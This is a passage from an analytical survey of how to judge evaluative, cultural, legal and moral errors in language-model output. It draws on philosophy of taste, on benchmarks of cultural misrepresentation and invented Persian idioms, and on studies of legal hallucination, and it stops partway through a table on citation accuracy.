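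Contextualism also implies that people don't disagree in some cases where they think they do. If John says "I'm a doctor", it makes no sense for Mary to reply "No, I'm not a doctor", but "No, it isn't fun" is a good reply to "This is fun". Contextualists can answer that the speakers mean a taste shared by everyone in the conversation. MacFarlane replies that he can overhear some ten-year-olds calling a knock-knock joke funny and think they are wrong, although he isn't part of their conversation. Kölbel adds that people can change their minds about taste. Someone who admired Matisse on Monday and stops on Wednesday may decide that his Monday belief "Matisse is better" was false, even though "I prefer Matisse" was true at the time. Contextualists who equate the two beliefs can't explain how one could be false and the other true.

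Relativists instead accept that the two people disagree, but hold that the truth of what they disagree about can vary from person to person. In Lasersohn's version, one of John and Mary asserts what the other denies, and whether it is true depends on a "judge" as well as on the time and the state of the world. "Roller coasters are fun" can be true with John as judge and false with Mary as judge. Kölbel revises the rule in his argument so that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. Under the revised rule, Matisse's admirer and Picasso's admirer can disagree without either making a mistake.

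It matters whose taste counts, since a language model may have none. MacFarlane uses the taste of the person assessing the statement. An assertion of $p$ made in context $C_U$ is accurate, as assessed from context $C_A$, if and only if

$$p \text{ is true at } \langle w_{C_U},\, s_{C_A} \rangle,$$

where $w_{C_U}$ is the world in which someone made the assertion and $s_{C_A}$ is the assessor's standard of taste. Sentence (c) is then accurate for a reader who likes candlelight and silence, if that is what the restaurant offers, and inaccurate for one who finds it dreary. If one annotator marked (c) as an error and another didn't, both could be right.

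Lasersohn notes that speakers sometimes adopt someone else's perspective. A parent may say the merry-go-round was fun, meaning fun for a two-year-old. Someone who says "Come on! It'll be fun!" to a friend is predicting that the friend will enjoy it. Promotional writing seems similar, so (c) may amount to a prediction that the reader will enjoy the atmosphere, which can turn out to be false.

Under relativism, too, a statement of taste needs support. MacFarlane holds that anyone who asserts something commits to defending it if challenged or else withdrawing it. A diner who loved the restaurant could defend (c) by describing the evening, but the data sheet contains nothing that supports it.

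Relativism about morals is more controversial, because it implies that "It is wrong to poison the customers" is true only from some perspectives. Kölbel lists moral value among the topics on which people might disagree faultlessly, but most of his examples are about taste, where he thinks the intuition is strongest. Lasersohn leaves open whether his analysis applies to words like "good" and "beautiful".

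The table gives the results for both sentences. For (e), the last two rows extend accounts that their proponents developed mainly for taste.

| View | (c) amazing atmosphere | (e) wrong to order the veal |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivism (Ayer) | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |
| Error theory | false, if it claims an objective value | false |
| Realism | true or false, and the same for everyone | true or false, and the same for everyone |
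| Contextualism | true if the speaker or the relevant group enjoys it | true if the speaker's or the group's standards condemn it |
| Relativism | true for people whose taste it suits | true relative to moral standards that condemn it |

Only Ayer's form of expressivism supports the second premise, and that view fits ordinary speech badly, so the premise is a weak reason for excluding opinions. A better reason is that evaluators can't agree on how to score them.

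### Vague is not the same as subjective

Other statements are hard to score because they use vague words, which have borderline cases. For example, the data sheet for the restaurant in Seoul gives its prices as low. A main course at 5,000 won is clearly cheap and one at 200,000 won clearly isn't, but people may hesitate over prices in between. They can judge the clear cases without consulting their feelings.

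Lasersohn distinguishes vagueness from subjectivity by what people can know. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that a vague word such as "thin" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. On matters of taste, however, people seem to have special authority. Someone who has tried the chili and liked it is justified in calling it tasty, even if an unusual tongue makes everything taste different to them than it does to other people.

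"Amazing" is both vague and subjective. Suppose two diners each give a restaurant's atmosphere seven out of ten, but only one calls it amazing. They differ about how high a score "amazing" requires, so an annotation guide could settle the matter by requiring at least eight. If one diner gives it nine and the other three, the same rule doesn't help, because the evaluator still has to decide whose score to use.

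In *Negotiating Taste*, Barker (2013) argues that people who call a chili tasty in conversation are partly setting the standard for what counts as tasty, as they would with other vague adjectives. If so, some disagreements that look like differences in taste are negotiations about a threshold. Reiter's example of a text that calls an attraction 10 km away "close" is mostly a question of threshold too, although he listed it among subjective statements. The distance is a fact, and a guide that defined "close" for drivers and for walkers would settle most such cases.

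### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Sentence (c) would be easier to check if it read "The waiters are rude". To call someone rude is to criticise them, but the word also describes how they behave. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, calls such concepts thick, and gives coward, lie, brutality and gratitude as examples. Scanlon quotes his explanation that they are both action-guiding and world-guided. That an answer would be a lie is often a reason not to give it. But whether it is a lie depends on the facts, and people who have learned the concept can agree on whether it applies. Thin concepts, such as "right" and "ought", have much less descriptive content. (Researchers who annotate cultural errors also call some of them thick, but they mean errors that take interpretation to find.)

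The exclusion argument fails for statements of this kind even on Ayer's view. He accepts that a sentence can both record an ordinary fact and express a feeling about it. If the waiters greeted every guest and apologised for a delay, "The waiters are rude" is factually wrong, whatever one thinks about the feeling. The study guide's description of the ending of *King Lear* as cheerful is wrong in a similar way, since Lear dies grieving over his daughter's body.

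People have to share a concept before they can use it to correct each other. A reader who thinks that nothing is blasphemous will not accept "The play is blasphemous" as an accurate description, even if it matches how believers use the word. Rudeness also depends on local expectations. A waiter who leaves diners alone until they call may seem attentive in one city and neglectful in another. Thick words therefore make some evaluative errors checkable, but often only by people who know the setting. Thick words don't help with (c) or (e), because "amazing" and "wrong" are thin.

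### Hume's qualified judges

David Hume thought that even bare praise could be mistaken. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he denies that all opinions about beauty are equally good, though he agrees that beauty exists in the mind and not in things themselves. He considers it as absurd to rank the minor poet Ogilby with Milton as to say that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

He explains the difference with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key confirms the factual part of their verdicts, that the wine contained traces of leather and iron, but it doesn't prove that the wine was good.

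For the rest, Hume relies on the joint verdict of qualified critics. Such a critic has good sense and a delicate taste, has practised and made comparisons, and is free of prejudice. An unprejudiced critic is willing to see a work as its intended audience would, so a critic from another country has to allow for local views and customs. By this standard, (c) would be mistaken if experienced diners who knew the restaurant and what people in Seoul want from an evening out agreed that it was dreary.

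The usual objection to Hume's account is that it is circular. If good critics are those who admire good works, and good works are those that good critics admire, we can't use either to identify the other. Hume replies that whether a person has good sense or is prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This works fairly well for practice and comparison, since we can find out how many restaurants a critic has visited without knowing which of them are good. It works less well for delicacy, because Hume says the best way to recognise a delicate taste is by appeal to examples that many nations and ages have approved. He therefore needs some agreement about what is good before he can select the judges.

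Hume's own essay shows how hard the test is to apply. He considers it absurd to rank Bunyan as Addison's equal, or Ogilby as Milton's, but many readers today would rank Bunyan above Addison. He also requires critics to be free of prejudice, yet dismisses the Quran as a "wild and absurd performance".

Good judges may also disagree, and then there is no joint verdict. Hume admits that some differences are blameless because they come from temperament or from the manners of an age and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show that one of these preferences is wrong. Differing opinions of a noisy dining room may be blameless in the same way. Later studies of expert agreement can show how common such differences are, but not whether they are blameless. Hume is less tolerant of moral differences. He would forgive an old poem for showing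 princesses fetching water, but not for its heroes' cruelty.

Hume's proposal also suits some words better than others. Lasersohn remarks that people may defer to a connoisseur about a wine's quality, but would rarely call the wine tasty if they had tried and disliked it. Similarly, an expert's judgement is more relevant to "It is a fine example of a Korean-Italian restaurant" than to "The atmosphere is amazing". An evaluator who used a panel of critics to score (c) would learn what critics think of the atmosphere, which may not be what the reader wanted to know.

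### Faults that do not depend on the theory

An evaluator can check an opinion for at least four kinds of fault without choosing between these theories or deciding whether the opinion itself can be true.

An opinion can rest on a false factual presupposition, as (e) does in presupposing that veal is on the menu. Sentence (c) presupposes that the restaurant has seating. If someone condemned the veal because the calves had lived in crates, one could check whether they had. Ayer himself thought that nearly all moral argument consists of correcting mistakes about facts like these.

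A statement can also misreport what people think. Sentence (f) does so by claiming that everyone agrees. Ayer notes that even "That is wrong" sometimes means that a particular society finds the conduct repugnant, which is an ordinary claim about that society. If (e) reports opinion in Seoul, it is false when most people there don't object to veal. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which meaning the writer intended, so a filter that removes every sentence containing "wrong" will also remove reports that a survey could refute.

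Speakers sometimes breach a standard they have invoked. Suppose the description continued, "It is wrong to eat young animals, so have the suckling pig instead." The advice violates its own principle, whatever one thinks about eating animals. Ayer allows for this kind of criticism too, since he thinks people can argue about values once they share a principle. Whether a suckling pig is a young animal is a question of fact. A few of the papers that Kim and colleagues audited define hallucination as output that contradicts itself, and those definitions would presumably cover this example. As written, neither (c) nor (e) mentions a standard, so neither can have this fault.

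Praise can also imply an experience that the speaker never had. Ninan (2021) points out that someone who calls a crème caramel delicious normally implies that they have tasted it, while someone who says that it contains gluten implies nothing about how they know. "The atmosphere is amazing" and "The atmosphere isn't amazing" both suggest that the writer has been to the restaurant, so a writer who hasn't been there gives a false impression whether or not the praise is deserved.

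This fault is probably the most relevant to (c), and it explains why praise written from a data sheet can mislead readers in the way that Reiter's rule forbids. It is less clear that (e) has the same fault. If "wrong" means that the veal is badly cooked, the sentence suggests that the writer has tried it, but a writer who means that eating veal is immoral need not have tasted it.

Ninan describes the implication as a default that context can cancel. For example, it doesn't arise when the speaker is clearly describing someone else's taste. A single word can also cancel it. "Apparently, the atmosphere is amazing" doesn't suggest that the writer has visited, but it does suggest that they have heard or read about the atmosphere, which the data sheet doesn't mention.

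## Cultural errors and the readers who notice them

Researchers who study cultural errors usually show model-written stories, advice or proverbs to people who know the place or the language, and ask them to mark what is wrong. Some of the errors they mark concern facts that anyone could look up, such as where a statue stands, but others are in sentences that a fact-checker would pass.

### Thin and thick evaluation

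The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to explain the difference between thin and thick description. A thin description records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description adds what the gesture meant, since the same movement could be a signal to a friend, a parody of someone else's wink or a rehearsal. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied this distinction to fieldwork and argued that researchers must interpret what people do within their culture as well as record it.

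Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, carried the distinction over to the testing of AI. A thin evaluation checks observable things, such as whether a landmark has the right shape. A thick evaluation relies on what members of a culture take a picture to mean. To find out what that involves, the researchers worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. The participants proposed pictures from their own surroundings, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They judged the generated images alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. Their complaints fell into five groups:

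- incorrectness, such as a badly drawn Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure;
- missingness, such as pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, that never showed a beach;
- specificity, such as Pakistani women in long dresses that looked more Arab;
- coherence, such as women in jewellery at a press club where women go to protest;
- connotation, such as a beard on every Pakistani man, which evoked a Western stereotype.

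Only the first group has a single right answer. For the others, participants sometimes knew that a picture was wrong but could say only that "there's a vibe". They also disagreed with each other. One Pakistani participant wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society", while another thought the pictures should show the culture rather than a small minority. Some learned during the workshop that people elsewhere in Pakistan celebrate Nauroz, a holiday they had never heard of in Lahore or Karachi. Being from a country therefore doesn't qualify someone to judge everything about it, which is a problem for any study that recruits its experts by nationality.

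### Stories set in India

Qadri and colleagues studied pictures and left open how their approach would work for text. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, used readers in a similar way to examine stories. They first showed GPT-4 stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life to 24 people at an Indian academic institution. From the readers' comments, they derived seven categories of what they call misrepresentation.

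| Category | In the story | A reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | a wedding guest wears a *mundavalya* | only the bride and groom wear this ornament |
| Unlikely scenario | someone plays a dhol, a drum, at school assembly | schools don't normally use it there |
| Cliché | filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian household | many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | the floor art at a Kolkata wedding is "rangoli" | the local art is *alpana* |
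| Factual error | a character visits a named market in Guntur | the market doesn't exist |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | "Phuphaji" is an aunt | the word means an uncle |
| Logical error | a school bus conductor hands out a ticket | school buses don't have tickets |

For the main study, six models wrote 540 stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indian languages. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Aya 32B. The 108 annotators came from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories set in a place they knew. Bhagat and colleagues call them experts because they were native residents of the region and native speakers of the language. A partner laboratory had tested their language skills in interviews, but they were not required to have formal training in the culture.

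The annotators marked 2,925 passages and found at least one misrepresentation in 88 percent of the stories. The average was 5.42 per story, or about one in every five sentences. These figures include errors in spelling, grammar and logic, so they overstate how often the models got the culture wrong. In the languages with the least text available for training, the total was about four times as high as in English, mostly because of language mistakes. Cultural inaccuracies were less common in those languages, at 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English, because the stories mentioned fewer culturally specific things. Only one person judged each story, so the 88 percent partly reflects how strict individual readers were.

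A model can also lower its error count by including less cultural detail. Llama 3.3 had the fewest misrepresentations per story, 3.5, but mentioned the fewest local foods, rituals, clothes and similar items, about 46 per story. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 misrepresentations and 87 such items, and readers found its stories the easiest to relate to. Bhagat and colleagues say a model can fail by leaving the culture out or by "hallucinating information about the culture". They use "hallucinating" only in passing, for inaccurate cultural content in general, and their seven categories don't depend on it.

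### Errors despite the right knowledge

To test whether the models simply didn't know enough about India, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 separate questions. In one story, for example, the statue of Paona Brajabashi stood at the Polo Ground, and an annotator objected that it is in the Khongjom War Memorial. This became a question about where in Manipur the statue is. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people checked them and made corrections where necessary.

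On average, the six models answered 76.9 percent of the English questions correctly and 59.8 percent of those in Indian languages. Their English scores were similar on questions drawn from their own stories, ranging from 71 to 87 percent. So a model that made a mistake in a story could usually answer a question about it correctly. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge can't explain most of the misrepresentations, and that the models fail to apply what they know when they write.

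This is convincing for English but less so for the other languages, where the models still got two in five questions wrong. The questions were also easier than the stories in some ways. A third of them were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so a model could guess. A question about a statue prompts the model to consider where the statue is, whereas a request for a story about a teenager in Manipur doesn't. Some of the questions about clichés asked which of two sentences was a cliché, which is a poor test of what a model knows about the place.

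The result resembles what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports a similar gap in conversations that hint at a country without naming it. People who had lived in the target country for at least five of the past 15 years checked whether the hints worked, but only for units of measurement, because subjective concepts have no correct answer. If unused knowledge is the main problem, asking a model to check its own draft for cultural mistakes may help more than giving it an encyclopedia, although neither study tested this.

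### Errors in four countries

*JuICE* (2026), by a team from KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, covers the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, sets of ideas and pieces of advice in English and the countries' main languages. The 44 annotators were native speakers of the local language who were also proficient in English and had spent at least half their lives in the country. Two annotators and two models (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) independently marked the errors in each response. The annotators then checked each other's marks and the models'. The team kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 marked passages.

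The team adapted its five categories of cultural error from Qadri and colleagues. It calls the first category "thin" and the other four "thick" because those four take more interpretation.

- Cultural inaccuracy is a false statement that anyone can check, for example that Universitas Gadjah Mada offers a bachelor's degree in environmental science.
- Cultural incoherence puts real things together in a way that seems wrong to local readers. One response said that modern Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Korean annotators recognised no such desserts.
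- A specificity error draws a cultural boundary in the wrong place. One response treated "religious activities" in Indonesia as the same thing as *pengajian*, or Islamic study, although the country officially recognises six religions.
- A connotation error gets the associations wrong. A story set in Indonesia called the scent of jasmine "typically a harbinger of peace". For many Indonesians, and especially Javanese readers, a sudden smell of jasmine suggests death and the presence of a spirit.
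- Cultural missingness is the absence of something that readers consider essential. A football fan in a Seoul sports bar was gripping a soda, when people there overwhelmingly drink beer with their chicken during big matches.

The team also recorded language errors, classing misused words as thin and a jarring tone as thick, as in the English slogan "Nailed It!" on a product for Korean students.

The boundary between thin and thick errors isn't sharp. The annotators only explained what was wrong, and a model later assigned the categories. In a sample of 191 errors, agreement was moderate both between the model and a person (Cohen's kappa of 0.56) and between two people (0.59). One example of missingness, a list of Indonesia's minority religions that omits Catholicism and Confucianism, counts as a thick error, but anyone with a list of the six recognised religions could spot the omission.

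Thick errors made up 46.5 percent of the errors people found, compared with 39.1 percent of those Gemini 3 Pro found and 24 percent of those GPT-5.1 found. But the models marked more passages overall, and the annotators agreed with 84 to 93 percent of the models' marks, depending on the country and language, compared with only 64 to 87 percent of the marks made by another person. Native readers evidently overlook many errors they recognise once someone points them out, unless the annotators were too ready to accept a confident explanation. Eight of the ten Korean annotators were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men, so older readers or Bangladeshi women might have marked other things.

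### What automatic checks miss

The *JuICE* team then measured how well automatic methods find the errors that people had confirmed. Precision $P$ is the share of the passages flagged by a method that match a confirmed error. Recall $R$ is the share of confirmed errors that the method flags. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A method that correctly flags one of 100 errors and nothing else has perfect precision, but its recall is 0.01 and its F1 is about 0.02. Two readers rarely mark exactly the same words, so the team counted two marked passages as a match if their shared words made up more than a fifth of all the words they covered together.

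The first method checked claims one by one, as *VERISCORE* does, but used a model that extracted only cultural claims, including implied ones. For instance, if a sentence said that a mother in Bangladesh had made paratha (a flatbread) and lentil soup, the model would extract the claim that paratha is a common breakfast there. The team looked for evidence in Wikipedia articles about the country or in Google search results, and counted unsupported claims as errors. The table compares this method with ten models that read the text and marked errors directly.

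| Method or model judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking with Google | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Fact-checking with Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
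| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Wikipedia had no evidence for 73 percent of the 15,134 claims, many of which were true, so checking against it raised many false alarms. Google searches found support for about 80 percent, including claims that a response had used wrongly. One response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief but presented it as specific to mourning the dead at funerals. Annotators objected because *han* is a much broader historical feeling. In 2,122 sentences like this, the search supported a claim but annotators had marked the passage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fact-checking, because the confirmed errors apparently included language mistakes, which checking cultural claims cannot find.

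The model judges did better, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nearly half of the errors, and more than half of the passages it flagged didn't match a confirmed error. Some of these false alarms may be errors that the team had removed because one annotator accepted them and another rejected them. Among the six best judges, recall ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracy and from 0.25 to 0.55 for connotation. It was lowest for missing context, at 0.19 to 0.31, probably because a judge that searches a text for faulty passages has trouble noticing what is missing. Stronger models released since then may do better.

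When the team counted only the errors that people had found, no judge flagged more than 48 percent of them and no F1 score exceeded 0.26. F1 probably fell partly because flagging a confirmed error that only a model had noticed now counts as a false alarm. The 48 percent figure is more informative because it measures recall, which doesn't depend on false alarms.

Adding definitions and examples of each category to Gemma 4's instructions raised its recall by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 hardly changed. Examples of thin errors alone lowered its recall in four of the five thick categories, which suggests that examples bias a judge toward the kind of error they show.

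Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, trained a model to detect cultural errors and got much higher scores, but with artificial errors and on an easier task. The model only had to judge whether a text contained an error, not find the faulty passage, and it was right about 80 percent of the time on a test where half the texts contained one. That figure isn't comparable with the F1 scores above. The researchers made many of the errors from wrong quiz answers, such as Christmas as the most important family holiday in China, and had a language model write the rest into correct texts. Such a test can only include kinds of error that someone already knows how to produce on purpose.

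The same test treats some minority opinions as cultural errors. In one item, a model has to answer a survey question as a typical Malaysian would. The most common answer in Malaysia was "Not too well", so the test counts "Not well at all" as an error. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that this may give too much weight to the majority. A model would be wrong to call "Not well at all" the typical Malaysian answer, even though a Malaysian could accurately give it as her own opinion.

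### Invented Persian idioms

*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) does call the cultural errors it studies hallucinations, but it defines the term narrowly. A figurative hallucination is producing or endorsing an idiom or proverb that sounds plausible but doesn't exist in the language. For example, when asked for a Persian idiom about someone who feels superior to others, one model answered with a phrase meaning "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. A correct answer compares the person to a special thread spun separately.

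A real idiom with the wrong meaning counts as incorrect but not as hallucinated. For example, one model, asked for an idiom about firmly resolving not to repeat a mistake, gave the Persian for "to break a vow", which means nearly the opposite. An invented idiom would also mislead a learner, but here the learner at least sees a phrase that Persian speakers use.

The benchmark has three tasks with 200 items each. In the first, a model receives a meaning and must supply the idiom. In the second, it must recognise fake idioms, some of which differ from a real one by a single word, such as "sun" in place of "moon" in the Persian saying "The moon won't stay behind the clouds". In the third, it must replace an English idiom with a Persian equivalent, and a word-for-word translation counts as a hallucination. Two native speakers with expertise in figurative language labelled the answers to the first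 and third tasks, and a third person settled their disagreements. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers, using human-written meanings for the first task and the average of two ways of asking for the second.

| Model | Idiom from meaning | Fake idioms accepted | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 61.8 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 56.0 |
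| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.5 | 83.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5 | 20.8 | 94.0 |

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Results also differed between the tasks. Qwen3 invented nearly all of its translations in the first task but rejected most of the fake idioms in the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented the fewest idioms in the first task but accepted most of the fakes in the second.

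The figures for fake idioms depend heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63 percent of the fakes when asked whether the idiom was fake, but only 3.5 percent when asked whether it was real, so it mostly answered "no" to both questions. The task also contains no genuine idioms, so a model that called every Persian expression fake would get a perfect score. A mixture of real and fake idioms would test whether a model can tell them apart.

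Hosseini and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, as judges for the first and third tasks. The judges' agreement with the human labels ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 to 0.60, and Gemini was usually closer to the experts. GPT-4.1 did worst on Qwen3's translations. The experts had labelled 94 percent of these as hallucinated, so a judge that gave every translation that label would have agreed with them more often than GPT-4.1, which agreed 59 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 often mistook an invented idiom for a real one with the wrong meaning, as a learner would.

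According to Hosseini and colleagues, fact-checking against external sources can't reliably identify invented idioms. A search can show that an idiom exists, but finding nothing doesn't show that it is fake, since people may use a saying that nobody has written down. An invented idiom is still a factual error, though a hard one to verify, because "This is a Persian idiom" is a claim about how Persian speakers talk, and they can say whether it is true.

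### True statements with the wrong emphasis

A description can also seem wrong to local people even when every statement in it is true. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compares what people and models treat as important in a culture. A survey asked people in Italy, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil and India which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture they considered most important. A model sorted the answers into 11 facets, such as cuisine, sport and religious rituals, and the researchers calculated each facet's share for each country.

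On average, architecture and physical spaces accounted for 45 percent of the answers and social customs for 14 percent. The other categories' shares varied by country. Communication, which includes language and gestures, made up 14 percent in South Korea but less than 1 percent in India. Cuisine made up 14 percent in France and 4 percent in South Korea. Architecture's large share may partly reflect the question, which mentions artifacts first.

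The researchers then prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe each culture, collected 425 responses per country from each model, and recorded which facets each response mentioned. The models' responses covered the facets much more evenly than people's did. An account of Korean culture that gave all 11 facets equal space would give each about 9 percent, whereas in the Korean survey architecture had 44 percent and sport 0.2 percent. For GPT-4o and Claude, but not Gemini, the match with the survey was also worse for countries that are culturally more distant from the United States.

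MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues measured each model's errors as the differences between its shares and the survey's, and found correlations of about 0.97 between the models' errors. They interpret this as a common bias from similar training data, and liken it to a tourist's view of a culture. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers subtracted the same survey figures from every model's figures. Three models that all gave every facet equal weight would have identical errors whatever the survey had found. The models' even weighting may itself come partly from the method, since a long response gets a mark for every facet it mentions, however briefly, while people typically named only a few things.

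It is also debatable whether a different emphasis is an error. The survey asked people what mattered most to them, but the models answered prompts based on realistic uses, such as planning a trip. A tourist who wants to know where to eat in Seoul doesn't need to hear about architecture. The emphasis is wrong only if the answer is supposed to tell readers what Koreans value, and then it can mislead them as a half-truth does. A reader who learns as much about sport as about customs may conclude that Koreans care equally about both.

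### Which of these errors are factual

Many of the texts in these studies are fiction, which *VERISCORE* and the definition by Xu and colleagues both exclude. Details in fiction can be invented, but readers object to a wedding guest wearing a *mundavalya* because they take the story to be set in the real Maharashtra, where guests don't wear one. To count this as a factual error, an evaluator has to extract the implied claim about Maharashtra, as *JuICE* did with the Bangladeshi breakfast.

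If implied claims count, a factual definition covers more errors than the label "thick" suggests. The table sorts the errors by whether they involve a false claim.

| Error | Example | Is there a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | the statue at the Polo Ground | yes |
| Wrong custom | a guest wearing a *mundavalya* | yes, about what guests wear |
| Invented idiom | the sun behind the clouds | yes, if the model presents it as a real idiom |
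| Wrong combination | black garlic in Korean truffles | yes, unless some bakery sells them |
| Wrong association | jasmine as a sign of peace | yes, about what people associate with it |
| Wrong scope | religious activities as Islamic study | yes, about what the term covers |
| Unlikely scene | a drum at school assembly | only if the story implies that this is normal |
| Cliché | a character who drinks filter coffee | no, unless the text says that everyone does |
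| Missing context | a soda in a Seoul sports bar | no, unless the text claims to be complete |
| Wrong tone | "Nailed It!" for Korean students | no |
| Wrong emphasis | equal space for sport and architecture | no, if each statement is true |

The jasmine and black garlic errors are thick errors that a factual definition covers in principle. A survey of Javanese readers could refute the story's claim that jasmine is "typically" a harbinger of peace. The claim about black garlic is harder to assess, because a single bakery that used it in desserts would make it true. An evaluator who relied on the factual definition would then have to accept the claim, even though Korean readers would still find it a strange thing to say about their desserts and the annotators' objection would be just as valid.

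The errors in the last four rows usually contain no false claim to extract. Adding beer to the Seoul sports bar scene makes it more typical but corrects no false statement, since some fans do drink soda. Reiter's rule covers a few of these cases, because a cliché or a one-sided account can leave readers with false beliefs about a country. But the rule depends on a text's effect on readers, and those most likely to be misled are outsiders, who are also the least likely to notice the error. A Korean who finds a slogan jarring has noticed that the writer doesn't know how to address her, but she has not come to believe anything false.

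In the description of the restaurant in Seoul, sentence (d), about tipping, is a thin error, and a travel guide is enough to correct it. None of the six sentences contains a clear thick error, but a small change would produce one. Suppose the restaurant were in Java and (c) read, "The scent of jasmine gives the dining room an amazing, peaceful atmosphere." The restaurant may well smell of jasmine, but the scent might make a Javanese reader think of a funeral. A method that extracts claims would probably keep the claim about the scent and discard the rest as opinion.

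## Legal, religious and moral errors

Lawmakers and religious scholars write down many of their norms. An evaluator can look up what a written norm says, but this doesn't settle whether people should follow it. For example, *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models using a rule from Chinese regulations that lets clinics use one donor's sperm to impregnate at most five women. If a model gives the limit as ten, the regulations show that it is wrong, but they neither confirm nor refute a claim that five is a sensible limit.

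### Reports and endorsements of norms

"The statute requires 30 days' notice" reports a norm, while "You ought to give 30 days' notice" endorses one. To check the report, an evaluator finds the statute, checks that it is in force in the relevant jurisdiction, and reads the clause on notice. A tenant who thinks the statute is unjust can still accept the result.

The statute can't settle the endorsement in the same way, because "The statute requires notice" does not entail "You ought to give notice". The inference also needs the premise that people ought to do what the statute requires. A clause ordering everyone to obey the statute would only add another requirement, and a reader could still ask whether people ought to comply with it.

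Some advice can be checked when it names a goal. For example, "Give notice if you want your deposit back" is bad advice if tenants get their deposits back without giving notice. A model may also state the notice period correctly but advise a tenant to spend thousands suing over a small sum, or it may give sensible advice but cite a clause it invented.

The wording often doesn't show which kind of statement the writer means. "You must give notice", for example, could be either. If the user asked about the law, an evaluator should probably read it as a report of the law, since the user will rely on it as one.

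### What a court decided

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first systematic study of legal hallucinations in public chatbots. They distinguished three types by what the answer conflicts with:

- the prompt, as when a model mischaracterises a judicial opinion that the user supplied;
- the training text, as when a model makes a creative argument that no lawyer has made before;
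- the facts of the world, as when a model misstates the law.

The researchers measured only the third type, misstatements of binding law, which no lawyer can use. A lawyer may welcome an analogy that appears nowhere in the training text, so deciding how much invention is too much takes a value judgement. When asked direct questions about randomly chosen American federal cases, the models hallucinated between 58 percent of the time (ChatGPT 4) and 88 percent (Llama 2). Those models are long out of date, but the typology is still useful. Every question called for a report of fact, such as whether a case existed or what it held. An error the press had already covered was also a false report. ChatGPT invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case, in which she had joined the majority.

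The third type treats the law as a fact, which works when a court has settled the point. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that legal rules often conflict, but leave open whether a model should then explain the conflict or keep to what the user asked.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, ask the narrower question of whether a cited decision supports the claim attached to it. Their benchmark, PARCEL, uses the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to say what the case stands for. They used a language model to write 849 accurate notes on 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025, and then to produce faulty versions of them. The resulting 3,396 notes each have one of three labels.

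| Label | Relation to the decision | How the model made the claim faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | the decision gives enough evidence for the claim | not applicable |
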